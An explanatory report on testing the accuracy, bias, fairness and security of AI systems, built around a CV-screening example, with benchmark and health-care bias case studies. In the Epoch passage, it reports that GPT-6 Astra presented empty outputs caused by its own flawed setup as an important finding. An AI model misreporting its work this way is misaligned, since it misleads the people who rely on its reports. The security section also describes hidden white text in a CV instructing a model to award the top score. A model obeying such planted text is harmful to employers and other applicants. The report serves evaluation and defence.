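# Performance, bias and fairness of AI systems: what can be tested and what can be proved

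## Four claims about an AI system and what would prove each

Evaluating an AI system means finding out whether it does what its makers, buyers or regulators claim. Most AI systems in use contain a machine-learned model, a mathematical function that a computer fitted to examples, instead of rules written by a programmer. Evaluators therefore can't check such a system by reading its rules. They mostly work from the outside, using test cases, statistics about groups of people and deliberate attacks, and for some models they can also prove things mathematically. Each method suits some claims and is close to useless for others.

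A tool that screens job applicants might score each CV, pass everyone above a threshold to a recruiter and send the rest a rejection letter. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official web guide to the EU law of that name, lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses of AI. The tool's vendor might claim that it is accurate, fair, safe and secure, and each of these claims has a different logical form.

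The accuracy claim is about the tool's average performance over a population of applicants. It requires a right answer for each applicant (whether they would do the job well), and it is true if the tool's decisions match the right answers often enough, say for at least 85% of applicants. The claim can be true even if the tool makes a hundred absurd rejections, as long as it decides correctly for enough of the other applicants.

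The fairness claim compares groups. Someone has to choose what to compare, such as the share of women and the share of men whom the tool passes to the recruiter, and how large a gap to tolerate, say five percentage points. A systematic gap of this kind is a bias, and an evaluator can measure it. Fairness is the further judgement that the gap is absent, small enough or justified. (Some definitions compare similar individuals instead of groups.)

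The safety claim is that a specified harm never occurs, whatever file an applicant submits. One such harm is rejecting someone whose CV the tool failed to read because the file was a scanned image and the software found no text in it. A single counterexample refutes the claim, however well the tool performs on average.

The security claim also covers every case, but an opponent picks the cases. An applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV instructing the model to award the top score. The claim is that for every CV x and every alteration a that an opponent can make without changing the applicant's real qualifications, the tool's decision on a(x) is the same as its decision on x. This means little until the claim specifies what the opponent can do, such as edit one CV, submit ten thousand, or add false records to the vendor's training data.

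### The basic quantities, with 1,000 applicants

Accuracy and group fairness are both measured by counting. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and we know which of them are suitable. In practice this is hard to know, because an employer finds out how the people it hired turned out but seldom learns anything about the people it rejected.

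| Applicants | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, selected | 192 | 64 | 256 |
| Suitable, rejected | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Unsuitable, selected | 36 | 32 | 68 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 324 | 288 | 612 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

A "positive" is a suitable applicant, and the tool flags someone by selecting them. The usual rates follow from the counts.

| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B | All |
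|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | suitable ÷ all applicants | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 38% | 24% | 32.4% |
| True positive rate | suitable and selected ÷ suitable | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | unsuitable and selected ÷ unsuitable | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | suitable and selected ÷ selected | 84% | 67% | 79% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 86% | 88% | 86.8% |

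The tool is slightly more accurate for group B but selects people from group B far less often. Accuracy doesn't reveal this gap, even when broken down by group. The impact ratio does, by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For group B it is 24 ÷ 38, or 63%. New York City's audit law for hiring tools relies on this ratio. Yet the true and false positive rates are the same for both groups. The gaps in selection rate and positive predictive value come from the groups' different base rates, so the same tool can meet one definition of fairness and fail another on the same data.

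For comparison, a useless tool that rejects all of these applicants is 68% accurate. Another useless tool, which selects all of them, is only 32% accurate, but it passes as fair (by selection rate), safe and secure. It selects both groups at the same rate, it never rejects an unreadable CV, and hidden text cannot improve anybody's result.

### Wing's framing: a system, an environment and a property

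Counting cannot settle a claim about every case when there are too many cases to count. For ordinary software, computer scientists have another method, formal verification: a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, which is an exact statement of the property it must have. Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, asked how far the method carries over to AI in *Trustworthy AI* (2020). The traditional task has the form

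M ⊨ P

which reads "the system M satisfies the property P". M might be a program whose processes take turns holding locks, and P might be "never deadlocks", meaning that the processes never end up stuck waiting for one another. A proof covers every possible run of the program, so nobody has to try the runs one at a time. Alternatively the attempt turns up a counterexample, a particular run that goes wrong, and engineers can use it to find the fault. Where M depends on its surroundings, verifiers add a description of the environment E and prove

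E, M ⊨ P

If M is the code that drives a printer, E could be a model of the operating system. Writing E down lets other people see and dispute the assumptions.

All three terms are harder to define for a learned model, most obviously M. Wing describes a deep neural network, crudely, as a vast tangle of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write, and adds that training may not produce the same network twice. A proof about last month's model therefore does not cover the retrained one. A trained network with its internal numbers fixed usually gives the same output for the same input, so Wing's description of such models as inherently probabilistic needs qualifying. Chance comes in through which people happen to apply, and through models, such as many language models, that pick their words partly at random. The distinction matters because mathematicians can prove theorems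 about a fixed function.

P is harder to write down. "Never deadlocks" is true or false of a run, whereas fairness properties involve probabilities and averages, and robustness properties range over continuous quantities such as the brightness of a pixel. There are several reasonable ways to formalise fairness, and some are incompatible. The right P also depends on the task. In Wing's example, a model that recognises cars on the road should ignore a dent in the door, while a model that inspects new cars in a factory should detect it. Some properties, including transparency and ethics, may have no formal version, and a property without one cannot be verified. The later journal version of *Trustworthy AI* suggests that legal and social norms could partly solve this by supplying the context needed to turn a vague demand into a question with a formal answer. A statute that specified a ratio and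 a threshold would do this for fairness, though it would not show that the ratio was the right one.

The environment is where Wing sees the most significant difference. What surrounds a screening tool is a stream of applicants, and the vendor has seen only some of them. Wing replaces E with D, for data, and writes

D, M ⊨ P

where D includes both the data at hand and the unseen data on which the model will have to work. Suppose that next year the base rate in group B rises from 20% to 40% while the tool's true and false positive rates stay as they were. Its selection rate for group B becomes 0.8 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 38%, the same as for group A. The fourteen-point gap has gone, and nobody touched the tool. A selection-rate gap belongs to a tool and a population together, and a proof about it has to say which population.

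A proof needs to cover only the populations that the real world produces, since the model is only meant to work on those. Wing gives the example of a recruiting tool trained on one set of applicants, which ought to be fair to future sets that are "similar", though that term still needs a formal definition. Whoever specifies the unseen data will tend to reuse the assumptions that went into building the model, so the proof could miss the same problems as the model. Wing suggests either checking the specification of D separately with statistical tools, or starting with one small enough for a person to inspect and refining it step by step. Both seem sensible, but the proof would still rest on the assumption that future applicants will resemble the specification.

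### Proof, statistical evidence and no known failures

A proof covers every case inside its specification and none outside it. Statistical evidence is weaker, but collecting it doesn't require understanding how the model works. The tester draws a sample of cases, counts the results, and calculates a margin of error. If the 1,000 applicants above are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 84.7% to 88.9%. (A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time.) The vendor's claim of at least 85% looks likely but is not quite established. The margin widens quickly for smaller groups. The true positive rate for group B is based on 80 suitable people, so its margin is roughly nine percentage points either way.

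A sample can disprove a claim about every case, but it cannot prove one. If an evaluator runs the tool on 1,000 randomly drawn files and it never rejects an unreadable one, the tool could still be making that mistake elsewhere. A tool that made it on 0.3% of files would pass this test about one time in twenty. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 0.3%. That may be good enough for the employer, but it still allows up to about 300 wrongful rejections in 100,000 applications.

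Even that bound fails when someone is trying to fool the model, because it assumes that future files are drawn the same way as the test files. An applicant who has found a phrase that fools the model will use it every time. Only a proof that covers every attack in a stated set can establish the security claim. A determined search that finds no successful attack is evidence for the claim, and the strength of that evidence depends on the searchers' skill and effort.

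The vendor also says that no failures have come to light, but two years without complaints is compatible with either a fair tool or a badly biased one. The claim is not based on a sample, and nobody knows how many failures would have been noticed if they had occurred. In hiring, there is reason to expect that few would be, because rejected applicants do not see the letters other applicants receive. The European Commission also gives hiring as an example of a decision where it may be difficult to assess whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged someone, since it is often impossible to find out why the system produced its output.

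### The model and the system around it

In Wing's example, M could be a self-driving car, with traffic, roads and pedestrians as its environment, or the vision model inside the car. The property that matters to a pedestrian belongs to the whole car. Wing leaves open when a property of a component "lifts" to the whole system, and which properties cannot be checked component by component.

The screening tool has the same layers: software that extracts text from files, a model that scores the text, a threshold, and a recruiter who reads what gets through. An employer that raises the threshold changes the selection rates of both groups without altering the model. If a recruiter favours one group among applicants the tool selected evenly, the hiring process is biased even though the tool passed its audit. Even a thorough test of the model on clean text will miss the problem with hidden white text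 if it starts in the extraction software.

It is sometimes easier to prove a claim about the whole system than about the model inside it. If a few lines of ordinary code send every file with no extracted text to a person, a programmer can prove, without analyzing the model, that the tool never rejects such a file.

### How governments separate the claims

The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* (June 2023), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), treats the main methods as separate techniques. Performance testing assesses a system against "predetermined quantitative requirements or benchmarks". A bias audit assesses whether there is unfair bias in a system's input data or in the resulting decision or classification. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish whether a system meets given requirements. Because the definition of a bias audit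 includes the word "unfair", the audit requires a judgement as well as a measurement. DSIT also maps the techniques to stages of a system's life. Performance testing and formal verification begin at modelling and design. Bias audits begin only at development, which is later than one might expect, since they cover input data and data gathering is an earlier stage. None of the eight techniques on the list is specific to security.

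For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act covers bias and accuracy mostly in separate articles. Article 10, on data, requires providers to examine their datasets for possible biases, and the Act sets conditions for using sensitive personal data to do so. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness (how well the system copes with errors and faults) and cybersecurity. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 also addresses systems that keep learning in use, where biased outputs can feed back into later inputs.

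Technical standards are meant to turn these articles into something an engineer can follow. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them and have also divided the subject. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists separate draft European standards (marked "prEN") for bias (prEN 18283), cybersecurity (prEN 18282), datasets (prEN 18284) and risk management (prEN 18228). The bias draft covers bias from data and from design choices in the algorithm, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body DIN. That is wider than Article 10's concern with datasets. The draft includes bias that the provider and the deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system", so its coverage will depend heavily on what they specify. The cybersecurity draft covers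 tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, according to its own DIN page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

None of this binds the vendor of a screening tool yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21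 October 2026.

Late standards were one reason for the delay. CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended one. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive result at public enquiry could skip the formal vote, with any comments left for the next version. The cybersecurity draft was open for public comment in Germany until 15 July 2026, and DIN lists the bias draft's edition date as November 2026.

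A finished standard has legal effect only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. The law then presumes that a system which conforms to the standard meets the corresponding requirements. In October 2026, EN 18286 was the only standard for high-risk AI with a published reference, and the European Parliament listed the rest as still under development. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a provider runs its organisation, and contains no test of whether a screening tool is accurate, fair or secure.

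## How performance testing works and what a score supports

Europe's AI Act contains no accuracy test, and critics objected to this while it was still a draft. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argued that the law would require a huge volume of documents without setting any testable level of quality. Nessler and Hochreiter are machine-learning researchers in Austria, and Doms works for the certification company TÜV Austria. They wanted every assessment to start from three things: a definition of the cases a system should handle, precise enough that someone could draw random samples from it; minimum performance requirements; and a test of those requirements on fresh random samples.

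### The steps of a test

An employer might require the CV-screening tool to decide correctly for at least 85% of applicants. Someone has to set this requirement before seeing any results. Nessler and colleagues think it should come from a risk analysis. In conventional engineering, an analyst takes the likelihood of a failure as given and plans around it. They argue that the developer of a learned model should instead decide what likelihood is tolerable and make that the pass mark. An employer worried about losing good applicants might set a stricter limit on wrongful rejections than on wrongful passes.

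The next step is to define the population of cases. No formula describes every CV that could arrive, so Nessler and colleagues instead use a written description of how a tester could gather one random case at a time. It must be clear enough that outside engineers who know the field would all read it the same way. For the screening tool, it might be "all applications to the employer's sales vacancies in Britain, in whatever file format people send them". A vaguer description, such as "job applications", would leave the tester free to pick easy cases.

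The tester then draws, say, 1,000 applications at random from that population. These applications must not have influenced the model, even indirectly, since a developer who has read the test CVs might design around them without meaning to. Drawing the sample after training has ended makes such influence much less likely.

The tester uses a metric to turn the results into a number. Accuracy is the simplest metric, but the useless tool that rejected everyone in the earlier example was 68% accurate, so a requirement that mentions only accuracy may miss what the employer cares about. Scoring also requires correct answers to compare with the tool's decisions. For hiring, experienced recruiters might judge each applicant without seeing the tool's decision. The score then measures how well the tool matches recruiters' opinions of who would do the job well, rather than how well it identifies people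 who would, and the tester should state this in the test report. Finally, the tester computes an interval around the score and compares that interval with the requirement.

### What 900 out of 1,000 establishes

Say the tool decides correctly for 900 of the 1,000 applicants. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the score and n is the number of cases. Here it gives 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0186, or about 1.9 points, so the interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%. All of it lies above 85%, and the tool passes.

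The tool in the earlier table scored 86.8%, and its interval reached down to 84.7%. With the same score on about 1,360 applicants, the lower end would have been 85%. But a tool whose true accuracy is 86.8% will score below that about half the time by chance, so a vendor testing on 1,360 applicants would have only about an even chance of passing. For a four-in-five chance, the vendor would need closer to 3,000 applicants.

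The formula is an approximation, and a poor one for small samples or for scores near 0% or 100%. For 49 correct answers out of 50, it gives an upper limit of 101.9%. For 50 out of 50, it gives a margin of zero, although 50 correct answers don't prove that a system is always right. In 1934 the statisticians C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published a method that instead uses the exact probability of each possible number of correct answers. The lower limit is the true rate at which a system would have only a 2.5% chance of scoring this well or better. The upper limit is the true rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of scoring this badly or worse. For 49 out of 50, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 89.4% to 99.9%. For 900 out of 1,000, it runs from 88.0% to 91.8%, almost the same as the formula's. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and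 usually a little more often, because it is usually slightly wider than necessary.

The calculation is simpler when a test has no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 trials and a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A single failure would raise the bound to 1.6%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n, which gives the earlier figure of 0.3% for 1,000 files. These bounds put the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for 300 successes in 300 trials allows a failure rate of up to 1.2%.

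| Test cases | Exact 95% interval for a score of 90% | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.2% to 96.7% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 82.4% to 95.1% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 86.0% to 93.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.8% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% | 0.03% |

A score of 90% on 100 cases is not enough to show that the system reaches the employer's figure of 85%. Comparing groups of applicants requires even larger samples (see the section on statistical bias audits).

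All these figures assume that the cases are sampled at random and are independent. If the tester uses whichever CVs were easiest to get, the formula still produces an interval, but it applies only to easily obtained CVs. If results are positively correlated, the same number of cases gives a less precise score. Suppose the 1,000 CVs come from 100 recruitment agencies, ten from each, and each agency has its own house style. If the tool misreads one CV from an agency, it will probably misread others. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same agency, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 1,000 CVs then provide as much information as about 357 independent ones, and the margin grows from 1.9 points to 3.1.

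*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models by researchers at Google, had a similar problem. Its 544 questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Among the twelve best models, the correlation within a family was 0.09 to 0.20. The researchers therefore calculated most of their intervals by repeatedly redrawing whole families at random instead of single questions. That method fails when a model has a perfect record, because every redrawn set is perfect too. Most of the models solved every family at least once in 16 tries. For those results, the researchers used a different formula, which gave an interval of 97.3% to 100%.

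### Sound arithmetic, wrong conclusion

This arithmetic doesn't help if the cases change after the test, which is called distribution shift. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 test CVs were ordinary text files, of which the tool got 874 right (92%), and 50 were scanned images, of which it got 26 right (52%), for a total of 900. A year later, scans have risen from 5% to 25% of applications, perhaps because people have started photographing their CVs with their phones. Although the tool hasn't changed, its accuracy is now 0.75 × 92% + 0.25 × 52% = 82%, which is below the requirement and well outside the interval.

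A tester who expects the shift can reweight the old results, as in the calculation above. But the test included only 50 scans, so the 52% has a margin of about 14 points and the new total a margin of nearly 4. Nessler and colleagues suggest drawing extra cases from critical regions in advance and adjusting the metric to match. Testing 500 scans, for example, would make the margin on the 52% much smaller. Neither reweighting nor extra sampling works for a kind of file that nobody anticipated, and Nessler and colleagues call such shifts an unsolved problem for certification. Monitoring the system in use, which a later section covers, can at least reveal them.

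Contamination means that test items, or information about them, reached the model during training. If 200 of the 1,000 test cases were in the training data and the tool had memorised them all, a tool with a true accuracy of 85% would score 88%. Leaks don't require copying either. A developer who tries 20 versions of a tool on the same 1,000 cases and reports the best result will report about 87%, even if every version is really 85% accurate. (That assumes the versions make unrelated mistakes. The more their mistakes overlap, the smaller the inflation.)

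For this reason, Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification. They argue that once sales depend on a known set of cases, nobody can rule out that some information about it has leaked into training. Public benchmarks need the same questions for every model, so they rely on keeping questions secret instead. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and withheld 432. Google holds the withheld questions and also makes several of the ranked models, so outsiders have to trust that the questions are kept secret.

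Answer keys can be wrong too. If 5% of the keys in a test are wrong, a perfect system will score about 95%, and a system that scores higher is probably reproducing mistakes. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families of questions that careful researchers had written to be simple and that most people could solve. They threw out 115, almost half, for ambiguous wording or pictures, incorrect reference answers, grading trouble, or variants that had changed the task. In one batch of benchmark reviews, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information to judge another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

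When a system answers in free text, the grader is another source of error, and the grader is now often another language model. *Humanity's First Exam* used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as its grader and had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 review a sample of the answers Gemini had marked wrong. From this review, the paper estimated that about 3% of such answers were possibly right, which suggests that Gemini was rarely too harsh. The review left out the answers Gemini had accepted, so it can't show whether Gemini was too lenient. It is also limited because Fable 5.2 was one of the models under test.

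### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

The choice of metric can matter more than any of these errors. *Humanity's First Exam* contains questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues had 18 models each answer every question six times, without tools. If a model gets c of its six answers right, its single-try score on that question is c ÷ 6. The stricter score is the chance that four answers, picked at random from the six, are all right. With five right answers, the single-try score is 83%, but the stricter score is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers leave out the wrong one. Multiplying the stricter scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

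The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the family score they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Much of that fall comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that got every answer right with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better than this because their mistakes bunch together. On some questions a model fails all six times, and on most it never fails. GPT-6.2 Astra went from 97.8% to 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, and dropped to 92.4% only when it had to do so for all four variants as well. The family score therefore counts much the same errors as single tries, rather than revealing a hidden weakness, but it counts them in the way that matters to someone who needs an unbroken run of successes.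 Gaps between models can be much larger on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the family score.

Which score to use depends on the requirement. The single-try score suits a person who asks a chatbot one question and can spot a bad answer. A company whose software reads invoices overnight with nobody watching needs something closer to the family score.

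Neither score estimates how often these models fail at everyday questions. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier panel had got it wrong, so the exam is a collection of known weak spots rather than a random sample. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the collection was complete, so the researchers did not pick the questions to defeat those 16. People working alone and without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people could solve. Nobody asked the same people to do the variants or repeat the questions, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

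### Benchmarks and the job

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. It can lack this even with clean data and a perfect answer key. For example, a company choosing a model for customer service would learn almost nothing from scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard academic questions. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that 41% of the exam is mathematics.

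To compare benchmark results with their own work, Epoch AI's staff give models tasks from their jobs, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grade the output against the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the highest average score, 65%. This is the share of items on the grading lists that their output met, not the share of tasks they completed, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that output. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer. They returned nothing in 22% of the runs, which GPT-6 Astra presented as an important finding about the models.

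A model's average score across grading criteria can be much higher than the share of tasks on which it meets them all. On a benchmark of long office projects from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the older Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

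In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. None of the six met the employee standard. The index ranks models against one another, so it could not have shown a buyer whether the leaders were good enough for the work.

A single number can also hide differences between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that October's joint leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were close on the index, at 166 and 164. Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone, while GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics.

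Epoch's results have weaknesses too. With only 11 tasks, a model whose results typically varied by 20 points from task to task would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way on its average. Giving every model the same tasks removes some of that noise from comparisons, but a gap between two models on a small set of hand-graded tasks is still much weaker evidence than the same gap on 1,000 questions. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one go. That keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but the average then understates how much of Epoch's work the models can do. The test also covers only research at Epoch, so an employer that wants to know how well a model screens CVs has to test it on CV screening.

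### What the proposal would require of a regulator

Nessler and colleagues want statistical testing to be the "indispensable, mandatory nucleus" of conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. A regulator who agreed could approve only providers that could state their population of cases, justify their minimum requirements from a risk analysis, and pass a test on independent random samples. Providers would also have to show all three to users, so that the people supervising a system know what it can do. Nessler and colleagues accept that collecting enough cases is expensive, but say it is unavoidable for many applications. They would allow some of the cases to be synthetic, but only with a precise mathematical justification for the particular system.

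Nessler and colleagues would also have the regulator drop rules on training data, such as those in the AI Act, which they call futile at best. Training does not give every example equal influence, so a representative training set guarantees neither an accurate model nor a fair one. They think only tests of the finished model can establish accuracy or fairness. They are right that the data guarantees neither, but inspecting it can still be useful, because an inspector may find a cause of failure that a random sample of 1,000 cases would miss.

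Article 9 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Providers may choose any metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and the article does not require random sampling.

The proposal suits a narrow tool that stays the same after approval. Each update can make a model better or worse, and only a new test can show which, so a vendor that retrained its screening tool every month would need a new random sample, with new correct answers, each time. Nessler and colleagues think it should be possible to allow a few small, controlled updates between full tests. General-purpose assistants are harder to certify. Their users write whatever they like and rephrase it until they get the output they want, so no method of random sampling covers what people will ask. Nessler and colleagues propose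 certifying only the response to a typical first prompt, which would leave the rest of the conversation uncertified.

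## How bias assessment differs from performance testing

The performance test of the CV-screening tool used experienced recruiters' judgements as the correct answers. Suppose those recruiters recognise all 240 suitable applicants in group A but only 60 of the 80 in group B, and make no other mistakes. A tool that copies the recruiters exactly will score 100%. By the same measure, its true positive rate will be 100% in both groups, so comparing those rates will show no gap. But the tool misses a quarter of the suitable applicants in group B and none in group A. Testing 100,000 applicants instead of 1,000 wouldn't help, because the recruiters' judgements of the additional applicants would contain the same error.

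A performance tester checks the answer key for mistakes but otherwise relies on it. Someone assessing bias also has to ask how the answers in the key came about and whether that process favoured one group.

### A score that was right about cost and wrong about illness

The best-known case comes from American health care. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to score patients and find those likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The study drew on a large hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores and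 what happened to the patients afterwards.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, with each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, regardless of group. With cost as the outcome, this score came close. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only this would have found very little wrong.

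Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with illness instead of cost. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, anaemia and kidney function than White patients with the same score.

Both results can hold because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. The paper points to practical barriers, such as transport and childcare, and to problems between Black patients and doctors, including low trust and doctors' prejudices. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate Black patients' needs, and improving its accuracy won't remove the problem.

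To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a correction. They compared a White patient just above the threshold for automatic identification with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are for automatic identification. Doctors influenced who enrolled, so the abstract's description of these patients as "receiving additional help" is imprecise.

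A real replacement would not match that result, because the simulation sorts patients by illnesses that can't be known when the prediction is made. The researchers also trained three new models on similar inputs, again without race, each to predict a different outcome. They then looked at the top 3% of each model's scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
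|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of the three models on the usual measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last.

Doctors' discretion made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

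The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect reference too. A condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it, and the Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits. If that left more of their illnesses undiagnosed, the true gap was larger than the measured gap.

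Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays found that the model caught only 33% of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A standard test was enough to expose this performance failure, but no test of how accurately the health-care score predicted cost would have revealed its bias.

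Assessors now look for this fault directly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a design-stage question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a statistical method for comparing possible targets. In the health-care case, a sample of 1,024 patients was enough for AEquity to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table. Neither the checklist nor AEquity helps much if nobody has recorded a better target. For example, a hospital that kept only bills could suspect the problem but would have no way to measure it.

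### Equal treatment from a tool that can't do the job

A bias test compares how a tool treats different groups, so a tool can score perfectly by treating everyone equally badly. This fault is easy to spot in the earlier example of a tool that selects every applicant, but products can have milder versions that are harder to see.

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested résumé screening on free chatbots from eight companies, 13 model versions in all. The study used three invented résumés: a strong candidate for a finance director's job, a reasonable one for a human resources manager's job, and a weak one for a senior job in fraud prevention. Three experienced recruiters ranked them in that order. Webster then made 18 copies of each, identical except for a name and email address that suggested a Black, Hispanic or White man or woman, plus a version with no name. Each model scored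 every named copy out of 100 three times.

The biases had no common direction. On the weak résumé, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave every group a lower average score than the nameless version, by 8 points for White women and 24 for Hispanic women. On the other two résumés, xAI's Grok 3 looked fair, giving each of the six groups the same average score as the nameless version.

Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for jobs they didn't match. For the HR job, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the HR manager 83, the fraud candidate (who managed a team at a bank) 61 and the finance manager 24. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89. Across all pairings, whether a résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores and none of the variation in Grok 3's. A company that looked only at the bias results might have chosen Grok 3, and would then have learned almost nothing about its applicants from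 the scores.

Grok 3's scores did reflect some differences, since the three résumés scored differently when each was entered for its own job. Webster also calls Grok 3's scores unreliable because of a reliability coefficient of 0.08. But that coefficient depends on how much scores vary between résumés as well as between repeats, so it can be low because a model gives nearly everyone the same mark. Grok 3's repeated scores for the nameless résumés hardly varied. The audit is also small, with three résumés and one prompt, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Its method is still useful, because any buyer can easily enter a résumé for the wrong job and check the score.

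Good performance doesn't guarantee even treatment either. GPT-4o was the best of the 13 models at matching résumés to jobs, but it scored the weak résumé 3 to 5 points lower with any name than with none. Since this happened for all six groups, comparing the groups would barely reveal it. Webster could detect it only because the study included a résumé without a name.

### Changed judgements without a right answer

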